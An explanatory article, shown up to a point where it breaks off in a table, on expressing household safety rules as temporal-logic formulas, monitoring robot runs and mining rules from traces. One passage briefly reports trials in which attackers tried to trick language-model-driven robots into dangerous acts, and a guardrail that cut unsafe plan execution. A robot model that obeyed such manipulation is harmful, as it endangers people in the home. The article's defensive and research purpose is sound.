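# Expressing household safety rules as temporal-logic monitors

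## Household rules, traces and monitors

Computer scientists developed temporal-logic monitoring to check how software and hardware systems behave while they run. An engineer writes a requirement as a formula about what must always, never or eventually happen, and a program called a monitor compares the formula with the system's behavior step by step. In a home, the system is a robot or a set of connected appliances and sensors, and the requirements are the rules people follow to avoid fires, burns, poisonings and drownings.

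Household safety rules are more urgent now that some robots take their plans from large AI models. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing such robots in simulated homes, lists hazards such as mixing incompatible cleaning chemicals, heating aluminum foil in a microwave and putting liquid too close to electronics. Task completion is a poor test of whether a robot avoided these hazards. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, notes that a robot can succeed despite contaminating food or letting go of something too early. For example, a photograph of a finished salad doesn't show whether the robot touched raw chicken just before making it. Checking this requires knowing the order of events, which temporal logic can express.

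### Ten household rules

Ten rules serve as running examples.

| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| MICROWAVE | Never run the microwave with metal inside. |
| HEATER | Keep things that burn about a metre away from a heater that is on. |
| RAW MEAT | After touching raw meat, touch no ready-to-eat food before washing your hands. |
| LID | Close a container before carrying it. |
| OVEN | Switch the oven off within ten minutes of taking the food out. |
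| STOVE | Do not leave a lit burner unattended for long. |
| BLEACH | Never mix bleach with ammonia or acids. |
| BATH | Never leave a small child alone in the bath. |
| KNIFE | Keep knives out of a child's reach. |
| CARE | Be careful when carrying hot things near people. |

The ten rules illustrate different forms a rule can take, such as a ban, a distance, an ordering or a deadline. They are not a statistical sample, so the share of them that formulas capture can't be used to estimate the share for all household rules.

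Official guidance supports most of the rules, though seldom in the same words. For MICROWAVE, the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA, 2020) bans foil and metal objects in its standard messages for fire educators. *Microwave Ovens*, a consumer page from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the milder advice that metal pans and foil "generally" should not go in, because they reflect the microwaves, which cooks the food unevenly and may damage the oven. For HEATER, NFPA asks for at least 3 feet (1 metre) between heating equipment and anything that can burn. *Heating Fire Safety* (2023), a US government handout, gives the same distance for bedding, clothing and curtains near a space heater. Neither source makes an exception for a heater that is off, so HEATER is less strict than the official advice.

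STOVE is even laxer. NFPA tells anyone who is frying, boiling, grilling or broiling to turn off the burner on leaving the kitchen for any reason, and New Mexico DHSEM's *Cooking Safety*, a state emergency-management page, adds "even for a short time". Under the NFPA messages, someone simmering a stew need only stay in the home and check the food regularly. The words "for long" in STOVE obscure the fact that the rule depends on what is being cooked. NFPA has since published a 2026 edition of its messages, which updates the advice on smoke alarms and lithium-ion batteries, among other topics, according to PHCPPros' *NFPA Educational Messages Advisory Committee Desk Reference 2026 Edition Now Available*.

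RAW MEAT closely follows *Preventing Food Poisoning*, guidance from the US public-health agency CDC that tells people to wash their hands every time they have handled uncooked meat and to keep raw meat apart from ready-to-eat food. People often break the rule. CDC's *About Handwashing as a Healthy Habit in the Kitchen* cites a 2023 observational study by the US Department of Agriculture in which participants failed to wash their hands correctly 97% of the time, and nearly half contaminated spice containers as a result.

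Mixing bleach with ammonia produces toxic chloramine gases, and mixing it with acids produces chlorine gas. Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* notes that urine and some window cleaners contain ammonia, and that vinegar, toilet bowl cleaners and automatic dishwasher detergents contain acids. Both the department and CDC's *Cleaning and Disinfecting with Bleach* therefore advise against mixing bleach with any other cleaner. This rule is stricter than BLEACH and probably easier to monitor, because a program would not need data on what each bottle contains.

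For BATH, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2025) warns against leaving a child unattended in or near water, including bathtubs, and says the watching adult should stay off the phone. In an earlier warning, CPSC tells caregivers to keep a young child within arm's reach in the tub and describes incidents in which a caregiver stepped out to fetch a towel or left an older sibling in charge. A child with a sibling is not literally alone, so even this plain rule needs interpreting before it can be written as a formula. KNIFE corresponds to the safety latches and locks for cabinets and drawers in CPSC's *Childproofing Your Home*.

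The other three rules have weaker support. NFPA recommends a travel mug with a tight-fitting lid for hot drinks, which is a narrow case of LID. The ten minutes in OVEN are illustrative, like the ten-minute stove limit in Zhan and colleagues' example. Official deadlines do exist for other kitchen tasks. CDC advises refrigerating perishable food within two hours, or within one hour if it has been somewhere hotter than 90°F (32°C). The word "careful" in CARE is hard to formalize, but the rule loosely generalizes two specific pieces of NFPA advice, which are never to hold a child while carrying hot food and to keep children 3 feet away from places where people prepare or carry it.

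### Traces and linear temporal logic

A monitor works on a simplified record of the kitchen. The record is built from atomic propositions, which are statements such as "the burner is on" that are true or false at each step. A trace is the sequence of steps in a run, with each step written as the set of atomic propositions true at that step. If someone lights a burner, sets a pot on it and turns the burner off, the trace is {burner_on}, {burner_on, pot_on}, {pot_on}. Any proposition missing from the braces is false at that step. The engineer decides what counts as a step, such as one second or any change in a sensor reading.

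Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about traces. It combines the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) with operators that refer to later steps. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for reasoning about programs.

| Operator | Meaning | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬gas_leak: gas never leaks |
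| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | F oven_off: sooner or later the oven is off |
| X p (next) | p holds at the next step | X fan_on: the extractor fan is on at the next step |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | kettle_on U boiling: the kettle stays on until the water boils, and the water does boil |
| p W q (weak until) | p holds until q happens, and holds throughout if q never happens | ¬door_open W mitts_on: the oven door stays shut until someone puts on mitts, and stays shut for good if nobody does |

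The formal definition starts from an infinite trace σ = σ₀σ₁σ₂…, where σᵢ is the set of atomic propositions true at step i. Write σ, i ⊨ φ for "formula φ holds at step i of σ". Then:

- σ, i ⊨ true at every step, and σ, i ⊨ p exactly when p is in σᵢ
- σ, i ⊨ ¬φ exactly when φ does not hold at step i
- σ, i ⊨ φ ∧ ψ exactly when both φ and ψ hold at step i
- σ, i ⊨ X φ exactly when σ, i+1 ⊨ φ
- σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ exactly when ψ holds at some step k ≥ i and φ holds at every step j with i ≤ j < k

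The remaining operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for true U φ, G φ for ¬F ¬φ, and φ W ψ for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0.

Evaluation begins at step 0, so a rule that is missing its G may apply only at that step. The formula oven_on → F oven_off requires the oven to be off eventually only if it is on at step 0. G(oven_on → F oven_off) requires this whenever the oven is on. Zhan and colleagues list the general pattern without the G but include it when they apply the pattern to an oven.

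This definition uses infinite traces, but a robot's cooking task ends. LTLf, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi set out in 2013, has the same formulas as LTL but interprets them over finite traces. Huang and colleagues build their benchmark on LTLf. G φ requires φ at every step through the last, while F φ requires φ at some step in the trace. X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step.

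These small changes can alter what a formula means. Over an infinite trace, G F door_closed requires the door to be closed infinitely often. Over a finite trace, it requires only that the door be closed at the last step, because at that step "eventually" can only mean "now". Finite traces also make the choice between U and W matter in practice. Huang and colleagues use U for the rule that a robot must grip an object stably until it releases the object. If a run ends while the robot is still holding a bottle steadily, the run fails that formula but would pass with W.

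### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

A monitor has to evaluate a run from only the steps so far, which are sometimes enough to establish a violation. If someone opens the oven door with bare hands, the run violates ¬door_open W mitts_on whatever happens next. The steps up to that point form a bad prefix, which is a finite start of a trace after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A safety property is one for which every violating trace starts with a bad prefix.

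A liveness property, by contrast, has no bad prefixes, because any finite beginning of a trace has some continuation that satisfies the property. G(oven_on → F oven_off) is an example. An oven that has been on for three days could still go off on the fourth, so a monitor can never report a violation. Most people would call this a safety rule, but it is not a safety property in the technical sense.

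Adding a ten-minute deadline to OVEN gives it a bad prefix, which ends at the first step after the ten minutes have passed with the oven still on. Zhan and colleagues put such deadlines in a separate class and point to metric temporal logic, which extends LTL with time bounds. Even without a deadline, the rule is broken under LTLf if the oven is still on at the last step of a run, but that verdict may come too late to prevent a fire.

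Some formulas combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, kettle_on U boiling is equivalent to (kettle_on W boiling) ∧ F boiling. A monitor can detect someone switching the kettle off before the water boils, which violates the W part, but on an infinite run it can never establish that the water will not boil.

### MICROWAVE by hand

MICROWAVE needs two atomic propositions, running and metal_inside. Its formula is

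G(running → ¬metal_inside)

or in words: at every step, if the microwave is running, no metal is inside. This encodes NFPA's outright ban and drops FDA's "generally". Here is a four-step trace.

| Step | What happens | True propositions | running → ¬metal_inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The microwave is off and empty | { } | true |
| 1 | Someone puts in a bowl with a fork in it | {metal_inside} | true |
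| 2 | Someone presses start | {running, metal_inside} | **false** |
| 3 | Someone presses stop | {metal_inside} | true |

An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. At steps 0, 1 and 3 the microwave is not running, so the statement is true whatever the bowl contains. At step 2 the microwave is running with a fork inside, so the statement is false. G means the statement must be true at every step, so the trace violates the formula.

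Steps 0 to 2 form a bad prefix, and pressing stop at step 3 does not undo it. Steps 0 and 1 alone are not a bad prefix, because someone could still take the fork out. The formula therefore describes a safety property, and a monitor can report the violation at step 2.

A trace in which nobody ever switches on the microwave also satisfies the formula. Logicians call it vacuous satisfaction when a trace satisfies a rule only because the situation the rule covers never arose. A robot that never cooks would therefore never violate MICROWAVE.

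### Checking a plan, monitoring a run, intervening

At step 2 of the trace, the fork is already in the microwave field. An engineer can catch the problem earlier by checking the robot's plan before it acts. A plan that puts in the bowl with the fork and then presses start violates the formula, and the check finds this before the microwave can be damaged. However, plans omit some details. In a cooking example from Zhan and colleagues, the plan includes an explicit step for turning the oven off, which is enough to confirm G(oven_on → F oven_off). The same plan is not enough to confirm that paper towels stay away from the hot oven, because a list of high-level actions does not specify where objects are. Zhan and colleagues check rules of this kind in simulated runs.

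Monitoring a run means checking the formula against events as they occur. Huang and colleagues convert each formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each step of the trace. They feed it the atomic propositions that are true at each moment of a simulated run. This catches events that no plan would mention, such as a bottle slipping in the gripper, but does not prevent them on its own.

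A checker can intervene by changing what the robot does next. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) check each plan from a robot's language model against an LTL formula. If the plan fails, their program replaces it with behavior that satisfies the formula. In trials where attackers tried to trick the robot into dangerous acts, the execution of unsafe plans fell from 92.3% to under 2.5%. The guarantee depends on the quality of the formula, which a second language model writes from general rules and a description of the surroundings.

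Microwave ovens have long combined monitoring with intervention. The US federal standard, as FDA describes it, requires two independent interlocks that stop the microwaves as soon as the door opens, plus a monitoring system that stops the oven if either interlock fails. Together they enforce the rule G(door_open → ¬running). Cutting the power works because a stopped microwave is safe, but it would be dangerous for a robot to freeze while holding a pan of hot oil above a toddler. For such cases, engineers can compute a shield, which looks ahead so that a safe action always remains available.

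## Collecting the rules from documents, residents and recorded behavior

A monitor or a shield enforces only the rules that someone has supplied. To apply NFPA's advice to keep anything that can burn away from heaters, a program also needs to know which things in a particular living room can burn. Engineers have looked for rules and such details in written guidance and expert knowledge, in residents' requests, and in recordings of what people and robots do.

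### Tagged objects and rule templates

Zhan and colleagues start from a hand-made database of hazards. They tag each category of object with properties that matter for safety whatever the task. Ovens, microwaves and stoves carry the tag "dangerous appliance", computers and televisions carry "sophisticated electronics", and water and oil carry "liquid". One expert assigned the tags and another checked them. Four experts in simulation and temporal logic then wrote rule templates with tags in place of objects. Their template for fire sources is close to HEATER:

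G(on(Fire_Source) → ¬next_to(Flammable, Fire_Source))

A program fills in a template by looking up the objects in the scene, reading their tags and writing one formula for every matching combination. If a room has two fire sources (a heater and a candle) and three flammable objects (a curtain, a towel and a newspaper), the template yields 2 × 3 = 6 formulas. If someone brings in a basket of laundry, the program adds two more without an expert's help. A stove and a washing machine tagged "dangerous appliance" each get a rule that they must eventually be off. Human annotators add a plain-English version of each rule, which Zhan and colleagues use to test whether language models can translate it back into a formula.

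Tagging is the weak point. If nobody has tagged a plastic chopping board as flammable, the program writes no formula about it, and the monitor will raise no alarm when the board melts against a burner. An overly broad tag produces unwanted rules. The sample of templates printed in the paper also covers only objects and appliances. BATH and KNIFE depend on whether a child is in the room, which a tag on the bathtub or the knife can't record. The template writers' expertise was in simulation and logic, which may partly explain the gap. Zhan and colleagues do not present their collection as exhaustive. Their 211 test scenes in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, cover 75 of its 115 object types.

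Huang and colleagues extended the tagging idea with ManipVerse, an ontology (a structured catalogue of things and their properties). It covers 262 entities, made up of 220 categories of movable object and 42 classes of fixture, such as sinks and ovens. The entities have 1,569 links to 60 properties, or about six links per entity. Each entity has a place in four hierarchies, which classify what it is (meat is a kind of food), what hazard it poses (contamination), what one can do with it (microwave it) and what role it plays in a task (a movable object or a heating fixture).

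Huang and colleagues took the properties from three sources and audited those from each. They extracted some from the simulator's own data about its objects and derived others with fixed commonsense rules, such as "uncooked meat is raw". A language model suggested the rest, which they verified against real settings. The properties derived from rules are the easiest to trust, because anyone can read the rule and see what follows from it. The language model's suggestions have no such derivation, so their reliability depends on that verification.

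Every property in ManipVerse describes a single entity, so rules about combinations have to refer to two or more properties. One such rule forbids running a heated fixture with contents that are not cookable. BLEACH would work the same way, with one property for products that contain bleach and another for products that contain ammonia or acid. But the catalogue doesn't show which combinations are dangerous. Sixty properties form 1,770 pairs, and the harmful ones still have to be identified by a person or a document.

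Huang and colleagues chose their eight safety categories using two official documents: the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, and the FDA's Food Code, a set of model rules for restaurants and food shops. These sources give their kitchen rules a firmer basis than intuition, and they also shape what the list covers. Workplaces and restaurants rarely have toddlers, and none of the eight categories concerns keeping a child away from water or knives.

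### What residents ask for

Residents know things that no manual records, such as that one of them forgets the stove on busy mornings, and smart-home systems increasingly let them set up rules in everyday language. In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*, Chan, Gharat and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people in the United States to create reminders by chatting with a language model. Each participant worked through six scenarios, of which the first was open and the others described situations such as food forgotten in the microwave or a retired teacher worrying that she had left the stove on. The researchers analyzed 233 reminders.

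Most of the reminders had little to do with hazards. By purpose, 116 were about habits, 76 about one-off tasks and 16 about appointments. Only 25 were alerts, the category for oversights and safety concerns, and 17 of those came from the microwave scenario. Participants also made up 84 reminders of their own, some in place of the one the scenario called for. These fell into seven types, led by household chores, and none was about preventing accidents. The study suggests that people won't volunteer many safety rules, but it can't show that they have none in mind, because the researchers asked for useful reminders rather than safety rules.

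People also tended to ask for reminders at a time of day. Of the 233 reminders, 165 depended on the clock, 47 on a recognized activity such as eating, 8 on a sensor reading and 13 on a sequence of events. In the stove scenario, 14 of the 25 reminders that followed the prompt were time-based. That number overstates the preference, because many participants switched to a clock time after the system had rejected their first request. An engineer can't recover STOVE from a reminder to check the stove at 8 a.m., because it is specific to one person's routine. An example function from Chan and colleagues is much closer to STOVE. It notifies the resident when the front door opens while the stove is on, which amounts to monitoring G(front_door_opens → ¬stove_on).

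The microwave scenario produced the most complicated requests. Twelve of 31 participants wanted something like a reminder when the food was done and another three minutes later. A program for this has to detect the door opening, the power rising and falling, and the door then staying shut. The system wrote correct code for only 4 of the 31 requests. Across all scenarios its success rate was 45.5%, and a revised version reached 76.7% with ten new participants.

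The first version also rejected any reminder phrased as "before" an activity, because it could not predict when the activity would start. Many safety rules have this form, including LID. A monitor can evaluate ¬carrying W lid_on without that prediction, by checking whether the lid is already on when someone picks up the container. It detects a violation as it happens, which is too late for a reminder but early enough for an alarm.

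Residents who write their own automation rules leave gaps of another kind. They usually use trigger-action programming, which pairs a condition with a command, as in "if the temperature rises above 24°C, turn on the air conditioner". Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Complementing End-Users' Requirements in IoT-enabled Systems*, describe such rules as fragments of a larger intention, often with missing conditions and overlooked safety constraints. Their program uses four language-model agents to fill these gaps. From the air-conditioner rule, one agent infers that the resident wants the room between 18°C and 24°C. Another adds the missing rule, which turns on the heating below 18°C. A third adds safety goals suited to the home, such as monitoring for fire, and a fourth looks for conflicts and has the others fix them, for up to three rounds. Compared with earlier methods, the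 program raised the rule completion rate by 43 percentage points and cut logical conflicts by more than 21 points.

The temperature example also shows why filling gaps needs care. An agent could carry out the inferred rule by switching on a free-standing heater. The resident never asked for this, and it could happen while clothes are drying next to the heater, which is the situation HEATER covers. The resident's rule contains nothing about fire, so the agent has to add the safety goal. AutoTap, a tool that the next section describes, avoids some of this guesswork by asking residents which states their home should never be in.

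### Mining formulas from traces

Specification mining infers formulas from recorded behavior or existing documents. With recordings, the problem has a precise statement. Given a set P of good traces and a set N of bad traces, which may be empty, find a formula φ such that

- σ ⊨ φ for every σ in P
- σ ⊭ φ for every σ in N
- no smaller formula meets both conditions

The size of a formula is the number of propositions and operators in it. Without the third condition the problem is trivial, because a long formula could describe each good trace step by step and exclude everything else. But that formula would also forbid every safe meal that nobody had recorded.

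The simplest method is template enumeration. An engineer writes down a few patterns, such as G(p → F q) or G(p → (¬q W r)), and a program fills the slots with every combination of propositions and tests each result on the traces. The second pattern has 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 versions with three propositions and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 with 20, which is still a small number for a computer. But the program can only find rules that fit one of the engineer's patterns.

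Here is how this works for RAW MEAT. Write raw for touching raw meat, wash for washing hands and salad for touching ready-to-eat food. Suppose a kitchen has produced five finite traces:

- Good 1: {raw}, {wash}, {salad}
- Good 2: {salad}, {raw}, {wash}
- Good 3: {wash}, {salad}
- Bad 1: {raw}, {salad}, {wash}
- Bad 2: {wash}, {raw}, {salad}

The cook washes too late in Bad 1 and too early in Bad 2. A formula remains a candidate if no good trace violates it and no bad trace satisfies it.

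| Candidate | In words | Good traces that violate it | Bad traces that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬raw | Never touch raw meat | 1, 2 | none |
| ¬salad W wash | Touch no salad before the first wash | 2 | 2 |
| F wash | Wash at some point | none | 1, 2 |
| G(raw → F wash) | After raw meat, wash sooner or later | none | 1 |
| **G(raw → X wash)** | After raw meat, wash at the very next step | none | none |
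| **G(raw → ¬X salad)** | Do not touch salad at the step right after raw meat | none | none |
| **G(raw → (¬salad W wash))** | After raw meat, touch no salad until you have washed | none | none |

Three candidate formulas fit all five traces, but only the last is the intended rule, RAW MEAT. G(raw → X wash) is too strict because it forbids throwing away the packaging before going to the sink. G(raw → ¬X salad) is too lax because it lets a cook touch raw meat, pause for one step and then reach for the salad without washing. Adding the good trace {raw}, { }, {wash}, {salad} would rule out the strict formula, which it violates, and adding the bad trace {raw}, { }, {salad} would rule out the lax one, which it satisfies.

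Daniel Neider and Ivan Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, removed the need for templates. They turned the search into a series of yes-or-no problems for a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of Boolean variables can take values that meet given constraints. Their method fixes a size n and treats the unknown formula as n numbered nodes, each of which is an operator or a proposition. The solver has to choose values for three groups of variables:

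- x(i, λ) is true if node i has the label λ, such as "G" or "raw"
- l(i, j) and r(i, j) are true if node j is the left or right operand of node i
- y(i, t, σ) is true if the part of the formula under node i holds at step t of trace σ

Some constraints make sure that the nodes form a proper formula, for example by giving each node exactly one label. Others encode the meaning of the operators. For example, if node i has the label X and its operand is node j, then y(i, t, σ) must equal y(j, t+1, σ). The last constraints require the whole formula, evaluated at step 0, to be true on every good trace and false on every bad one. If the solver succeeds, the x, l and r variables define a formula. If it fails, no formula of size n fits the traces, and the program tries n + 1, so the first formula it finds is one of the smallest possible.

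Neider and Gavran worked with infinite traces that end in a repeating loop, but their encoding also works for finite traces if X is false at the last step. The five kitchen traces have 14 steps in total, so a search at size 5 needs only 5 × 14 = 70 y variables. The number of possible formulas grows much faster than the number of y variables, and for larger problems Neider and Gavran added a second algorithm that combines small formulas in a decision tree.

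In the kitchen example, choosing the smallest formula gives the wrong rule. G(raw → X wash) has five symbols, while RAW MEAT as written in the table has seven, so a search that tries smaller formulas first would stop at size five or earlier and never reach the real rule. Preferring short formulas is reasonable when nothing else is known, but a safety rule with an exception or a waiting period is often longer than a cruder rule that fits the same recordings.

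### Rules, habits and accidents that left no trace

Most homes could supply only good traces, or at least traces in which nothing went wrong. Without the two bad traces, five of the seven candidates in the table fit the data, including F wash. So does the formula "true", which is smaller than all of them and fits every trace. The smallest-formula method therefore returns "true", which is useless as a safety rule, and mining requires another criterion for choosing among formulas.

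Bayesian inference supplies one. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, built candidate formulas from three kinds of statement, namely that something always holds, that something eventually happens, and that one thing happens before another. They then ranked the candidates with Bayes' rule:

P(φ | demonstrations) ∝ P(φ) × P(demonstrations | φ)

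P(φ) is how plausible the formula was before any demonstrations were considered. The second factor is larger for formulas that allow fewer traces, because if a demonstrator picks at random among the allowed traces, each one is more likely to be picked. Shah and colleagues approximate this effect, since counting traces exactly takes a lot of computation. In a test where people set a dinner table, the inferred specifications were more than 90% similar to the true ones.

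This works well for learning a task, but it can turn a habit into a rule. Suppose a kitchen trace has three steps, each exactly one of raw, wash and salad. Of the 27 possible traces, RAW MEAT allows 21 and the stricter G(raw → X wash) allows 12. A demonstration that satisfies both formulas therefore favors the strict one by a factor of 1.75. If a cook always goes straight from the meat to the sink, ten demonstrations favor the strict formula by a factor of about 270. A prior that favors lax formulas only delays this result, because every further demonstration multiplies the ratio. One good trace with a pause before washing would rule out the strict formula, but this cook never produces one.

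In an experiment in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) found that their program had learned a habit in the demonstrations as a rule. The robot moves on a grid with lava, water, drying carpets and charging stations. It must reach a charger, and if it gets wet, it must first dry off on a carpet. The program learns an automaton instead of a formula. It arranges the demonstrations in a tree, merges branches that appear to continue in the same way, and attaches probabilities that record which routes the demonstrator prefers. From five demonstrations, it learned in under a hundredth of a second that the robot must visit the carpet between the water and the charger. It also learned that the robot must reach the charger exactly one step after leaving the carpet, because every demonstration with a carpet happened to go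 that way.

Watanabe and colleagues point out that including the one-step habit is correct if the demonstrator meant it, and that more samples would remove it otherwise. An earlier method, which took 95 seconds on the same five demonstrations, did not pick up the habit because its formulas had no X (next) operator. Leaving out X is a sensible precaution for household rules, since few of them depend on the next step, but a method without X can still learn habits of order. For example, if a cook always makes the salad before touching the meat, a formula with W (weak until) can express that routine.

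A more serious failure appeared when the researchers changed a setting that controls how readily the program merges branches. At 0.4 it learned the rule about drying off. At 4 it produced a smaller automaton that required only reaching the charger, wet or dry. Choosing the right setting is an open problem, so the researchers wrote the safety rule themselves as an LTL formula and had the program learn only the task. In one version, the program learns first and then removes every unsafe trace. This always works, but it produced an automaton with 13 states and distorted the learned preferences. In the other version, the program blocks any merge that would treat two states of the safety rule as one. This produced a smaller automaton and reduced the average error in its probabilities from 1.65 × 10⁻³ to 7.42 × 10⁻⁵. A planner can then use the learned automaton to complete the task whatever the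 modeled surroundings do, such as when a robot mixes a cocktail next to a person who may borrow a bottle.

The second version also assumes that no demonstration breaks the safety rule, but real demonstrations sometimes do. Huang and colleagues ran their monitors on recordings of people steering robots through successful kitchen tasks. The operators violated 0.73% of the rule instances checked, for example by bumping into fixtures or setting objects down hard. A miner that requires perfect agreement would discard a correct rule after one such bump. People usually break some household rules, as they did with handwashing in the study that CDC cites. If an engineer treated recordings of ordinary kitchens as good traces, the miner would discard RAW MEAT almost at once.

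Recordings may contain no evidence of rare hazards. If a household mixes bleach with an acidic cleaner once every twenty years on average, a year of recordings has about a 95% chance of containing no such accident. Recording a hundred homes for a year would capture about five, but someone would have to find them and label them as bad. No one could responsibly stage a bad trace for BATH.

Robot datasets have similar gaps. Huang and colleagues applied 20 detailed rules to LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and six were never triggered because the tasks included no raw food, tap or push button. When raw is false at every step, G(raw → X wash) and G(raw → ¬X wash) are both satisfied vacuously, so a miner cannot determine from the data whether to require washing or forbid it.

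Simulation can provide some of the missing accidents. Zhan and colleagues deliberately place hazards in their scenes, such as flammable objects along the robot's path. An agent acting in these scenes could produce as many bad traces as rule mining requires. But the scenes contain only hazards for which someone has already written a template, so mining would mostly recover rules that the experts already knew.

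### A language model that proposes rules

A language model can add knowledge that the traces lack, because its training text includes descriptions of kitchens. *LOGICGUARD* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses one language model, the critic, to write LTL rules for another, the actor. The actor chooses the robot's next action from a description of the scene. A checker compares the action with the current rules and, if it violates one, makes the actor choose again. After a run ends, the critic reads the whole trace and proposes new rules, which the checker applies from then on. The actor was GPT-4.1 and the critic o3-mini, both OpenAI models from early 2025.

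Every proposed rule has the form

G(φₛ → X φₐ)

where φₛ describes a situation and φₐ permits or forbids an action. In tests with the video game Minecraft, one rule stops the agent from making a wooden pickaxe when it already has one. The critic may only describe situations that occurred in the run, so an engineer can trace each rule to the step that prompted it. Gokhale and colleagues also prove that a run of N steps can yield at most N rules if every situation must keep at least one permitted action.

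The critic looks for wasted or repeated actions and for error messages, such as the one the agent gets when it tries to soak a rag without turning on the tap. If the critic finds that the existing rules leave the agent nothing to do, it relaxes them.

On 100 simulated household tasks, the agent completed 47% without the critic and 72% with it. The researchers ran the critic for up to two rounds on tasks the agent had failed, so part of the gain may come from trying again. In Minecraft, the average number of actions needed to obtain a diamond fell from 45.5 to 35.8, and all five runs succeeded, up from four. The share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%.

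These are large improvements in competence, but they are weaker evidence of household safety, because the paper counts an action as unsafe if it fails or breaks the rules of the game. Gokhale and colleagues distinguish safety constraints, which experts write, from performance constraints, which the critic induces. The household experiments used only the critic's constraints.

The method works largely because of the error messages. A simulator immediately reports that the agent can't soak a rag under a dry tap, which labels the step as bad with no extra work. A real kitchen gives no such signal when a robot leaves a tea towel beside a lit burner. Usually nothing happens, so a critic that checks the trace for failures would find a successful meal. The critic might still flag the towel if its training data covered kitchen fires, but then the rule would come from its training, and the trace would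 only have prompted it.

The rules are also limited in form, since each one links a situation to the next action and can't depend on earlier steps. RAW MEAT can be written this way only if the engineer adds a proposition such as hands_contaminated, which stays true from contact until the next wash. Gokhale and colleagues found that missing or clumsy propositions were the most common reason for failure on the household tasks.

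LogicGuard also deletes a rule if the actor triggers it more than a set number of times, so that the agent can try something else. This is sensible for a rule about pickaxes, since a rule that keeps blocking the agent is probably wrong. But MICROWAVE has to stay even if a robot triggers it just as often by repeatedly trying to start the microwave with a fork inside.

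## Choosing a formula for each rule

After stating a rule in words, an engineer chooses a formula for it. Engineers rarely have to write one from scratch, because most requirements take one of a few forms. In 1999 the software researchers Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of these forms, which they called specification patterns. Of the 555 requirements they had collected, 92% fitted a pattern in the catalogue. Each pattern pairs a ready-made formula with a scope, such as "throughout the run" or "after one event until another".

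### Five classes and a procedure

Five classes are enough for the household rules that have a clear formula.

| Class | Question | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | What must never be true? | G ¬p | BLEACH: G ¬bleach_mixed |
| Conditional prohibition | What must not be true while something else is? | G(p → ¬q) | MICROWAVE: G(running → ¬metal_inside) |
| Prerequisite | What has to come first? | ¬q W p | LID: ¬carrying W lid_on |
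| Response | What has to follow? | G(p → F q) | G(oven_on → F oven_off) |
| Deadline | What has to follow, and how soon? | G(p → F[0,t] q) | OVEN: G(food_out → F[0,10] oven_off) |

F[0,t] q means q holds now or at some step within the next t units of time. The 1999 catalogue has patterns for the first four classes, under names such as "absence" and "precedence", but none for a deadline in minutes.

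Zhan and colleagues sort their rules into three classes and put prerequisites and responses in the same class. Separating them is useful because a monitor can detect a skipped prerequisite immediately but may never be able to report a missing response.

An engineer can get from a sentence to a formula in five steps:

1. List the atomic propositions. Mark each one as a state, which lasts (the oven is on), or an event, which is true for a single step (someone takes the food out).
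2. Find what makes the rule start to apply and what makes it stop.
3. Pick the class. If the rule amounts to two states that must never coincide, it is a conditional prohibition, even if the English contains "before" or "until".
4. Fill in the pattern and replace vague words such as "long" with numbers.
5. Try the formula by hand on four short traces: one that keeps the rule, one that breaks it, one in which nothing happens and one that stops halfway.

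The classes overlap. G(running → ¬metal_inside) is equivalent to the plain prohibition G ¬(running ∧ metal_inside), so for MICROWAVE the choice affects only how easily people can read the formula.

### Encoding five of the rules

In the table, steps are one minute apart for OVEN and STOVE, and "unattended" is short for burner_on ∧ ¬person_present. The five minutes in STOVE are illustrative.

| Rule | Formula | In words | A trace that violates it |
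|---|---|---|---|
| HEATER | G(heater_on → ¬flammable_near) | Whenever the heater is on, nothing that burns is near it. | {heater_on}, {heater_on, flammable_near} |
| RAW MEAT | G(raw → (¬salad W wash)) | After touching raw meat, touch no ready-to-eat food until you have washed. | {raw}, { }, {salad} |
| LID | G(carrying → lid_on) | Whenever someone is carrying the container, its lid is on. | {lid_on}, { }, {carrying} |
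| OVEN | G(food_out → F[0,10] oven_off) | Once the food is out, the oven is off within ten minutes. | {food_out}, then ten steps of { } |
| STOVE | G(unattended → F[0,5] ¬unattended) | If a lit burner is unattended, someone returns or turns it off within five minutes. | six steps of {burner_on} in a row |

HEATER is the simplest of the five. The proposition flammable_near depends on a distance that sensors have to measure. An engineer who wants to follow the stricter official advice can drop the condition and write G ¬flammable_near.

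RAW MEAT combines a ban with a scope. After touching raw meat, the cook may not touch salad until they wash. The outer G restarts the ban each time the cook touches meat. A cook who handles chicken and leaves the kitchen without washing still satisfies this formula if they never touch ready-to-eat food. CDC's advice to wash every time is therefore a separate rule, a deadline of the form G(raw → F[0,t] wash). Huang and colleagues use a wider ban. After touching raw food, their robot may not touch anything clean, such as a bowl, until it has sanitized.

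The table encodes LID as a conditional prohibition, although it looks like a prerequisite. Comparing three candidate formulas on three traces shows why. In the second formula, the event pick_up is true at the first step of carrying.

| Formula | Never closed: { }, {carrying} | Closed, then reopened: {lid_on}, { }, {carrying} | Lid falls off on the way: {lid_on}, {lid_on, carrying}, {carrying} |
|---|---|---|---|
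| ¬carrying W lid_on | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| G(X pick_up → lid_on) | violated | violated | satisfied |
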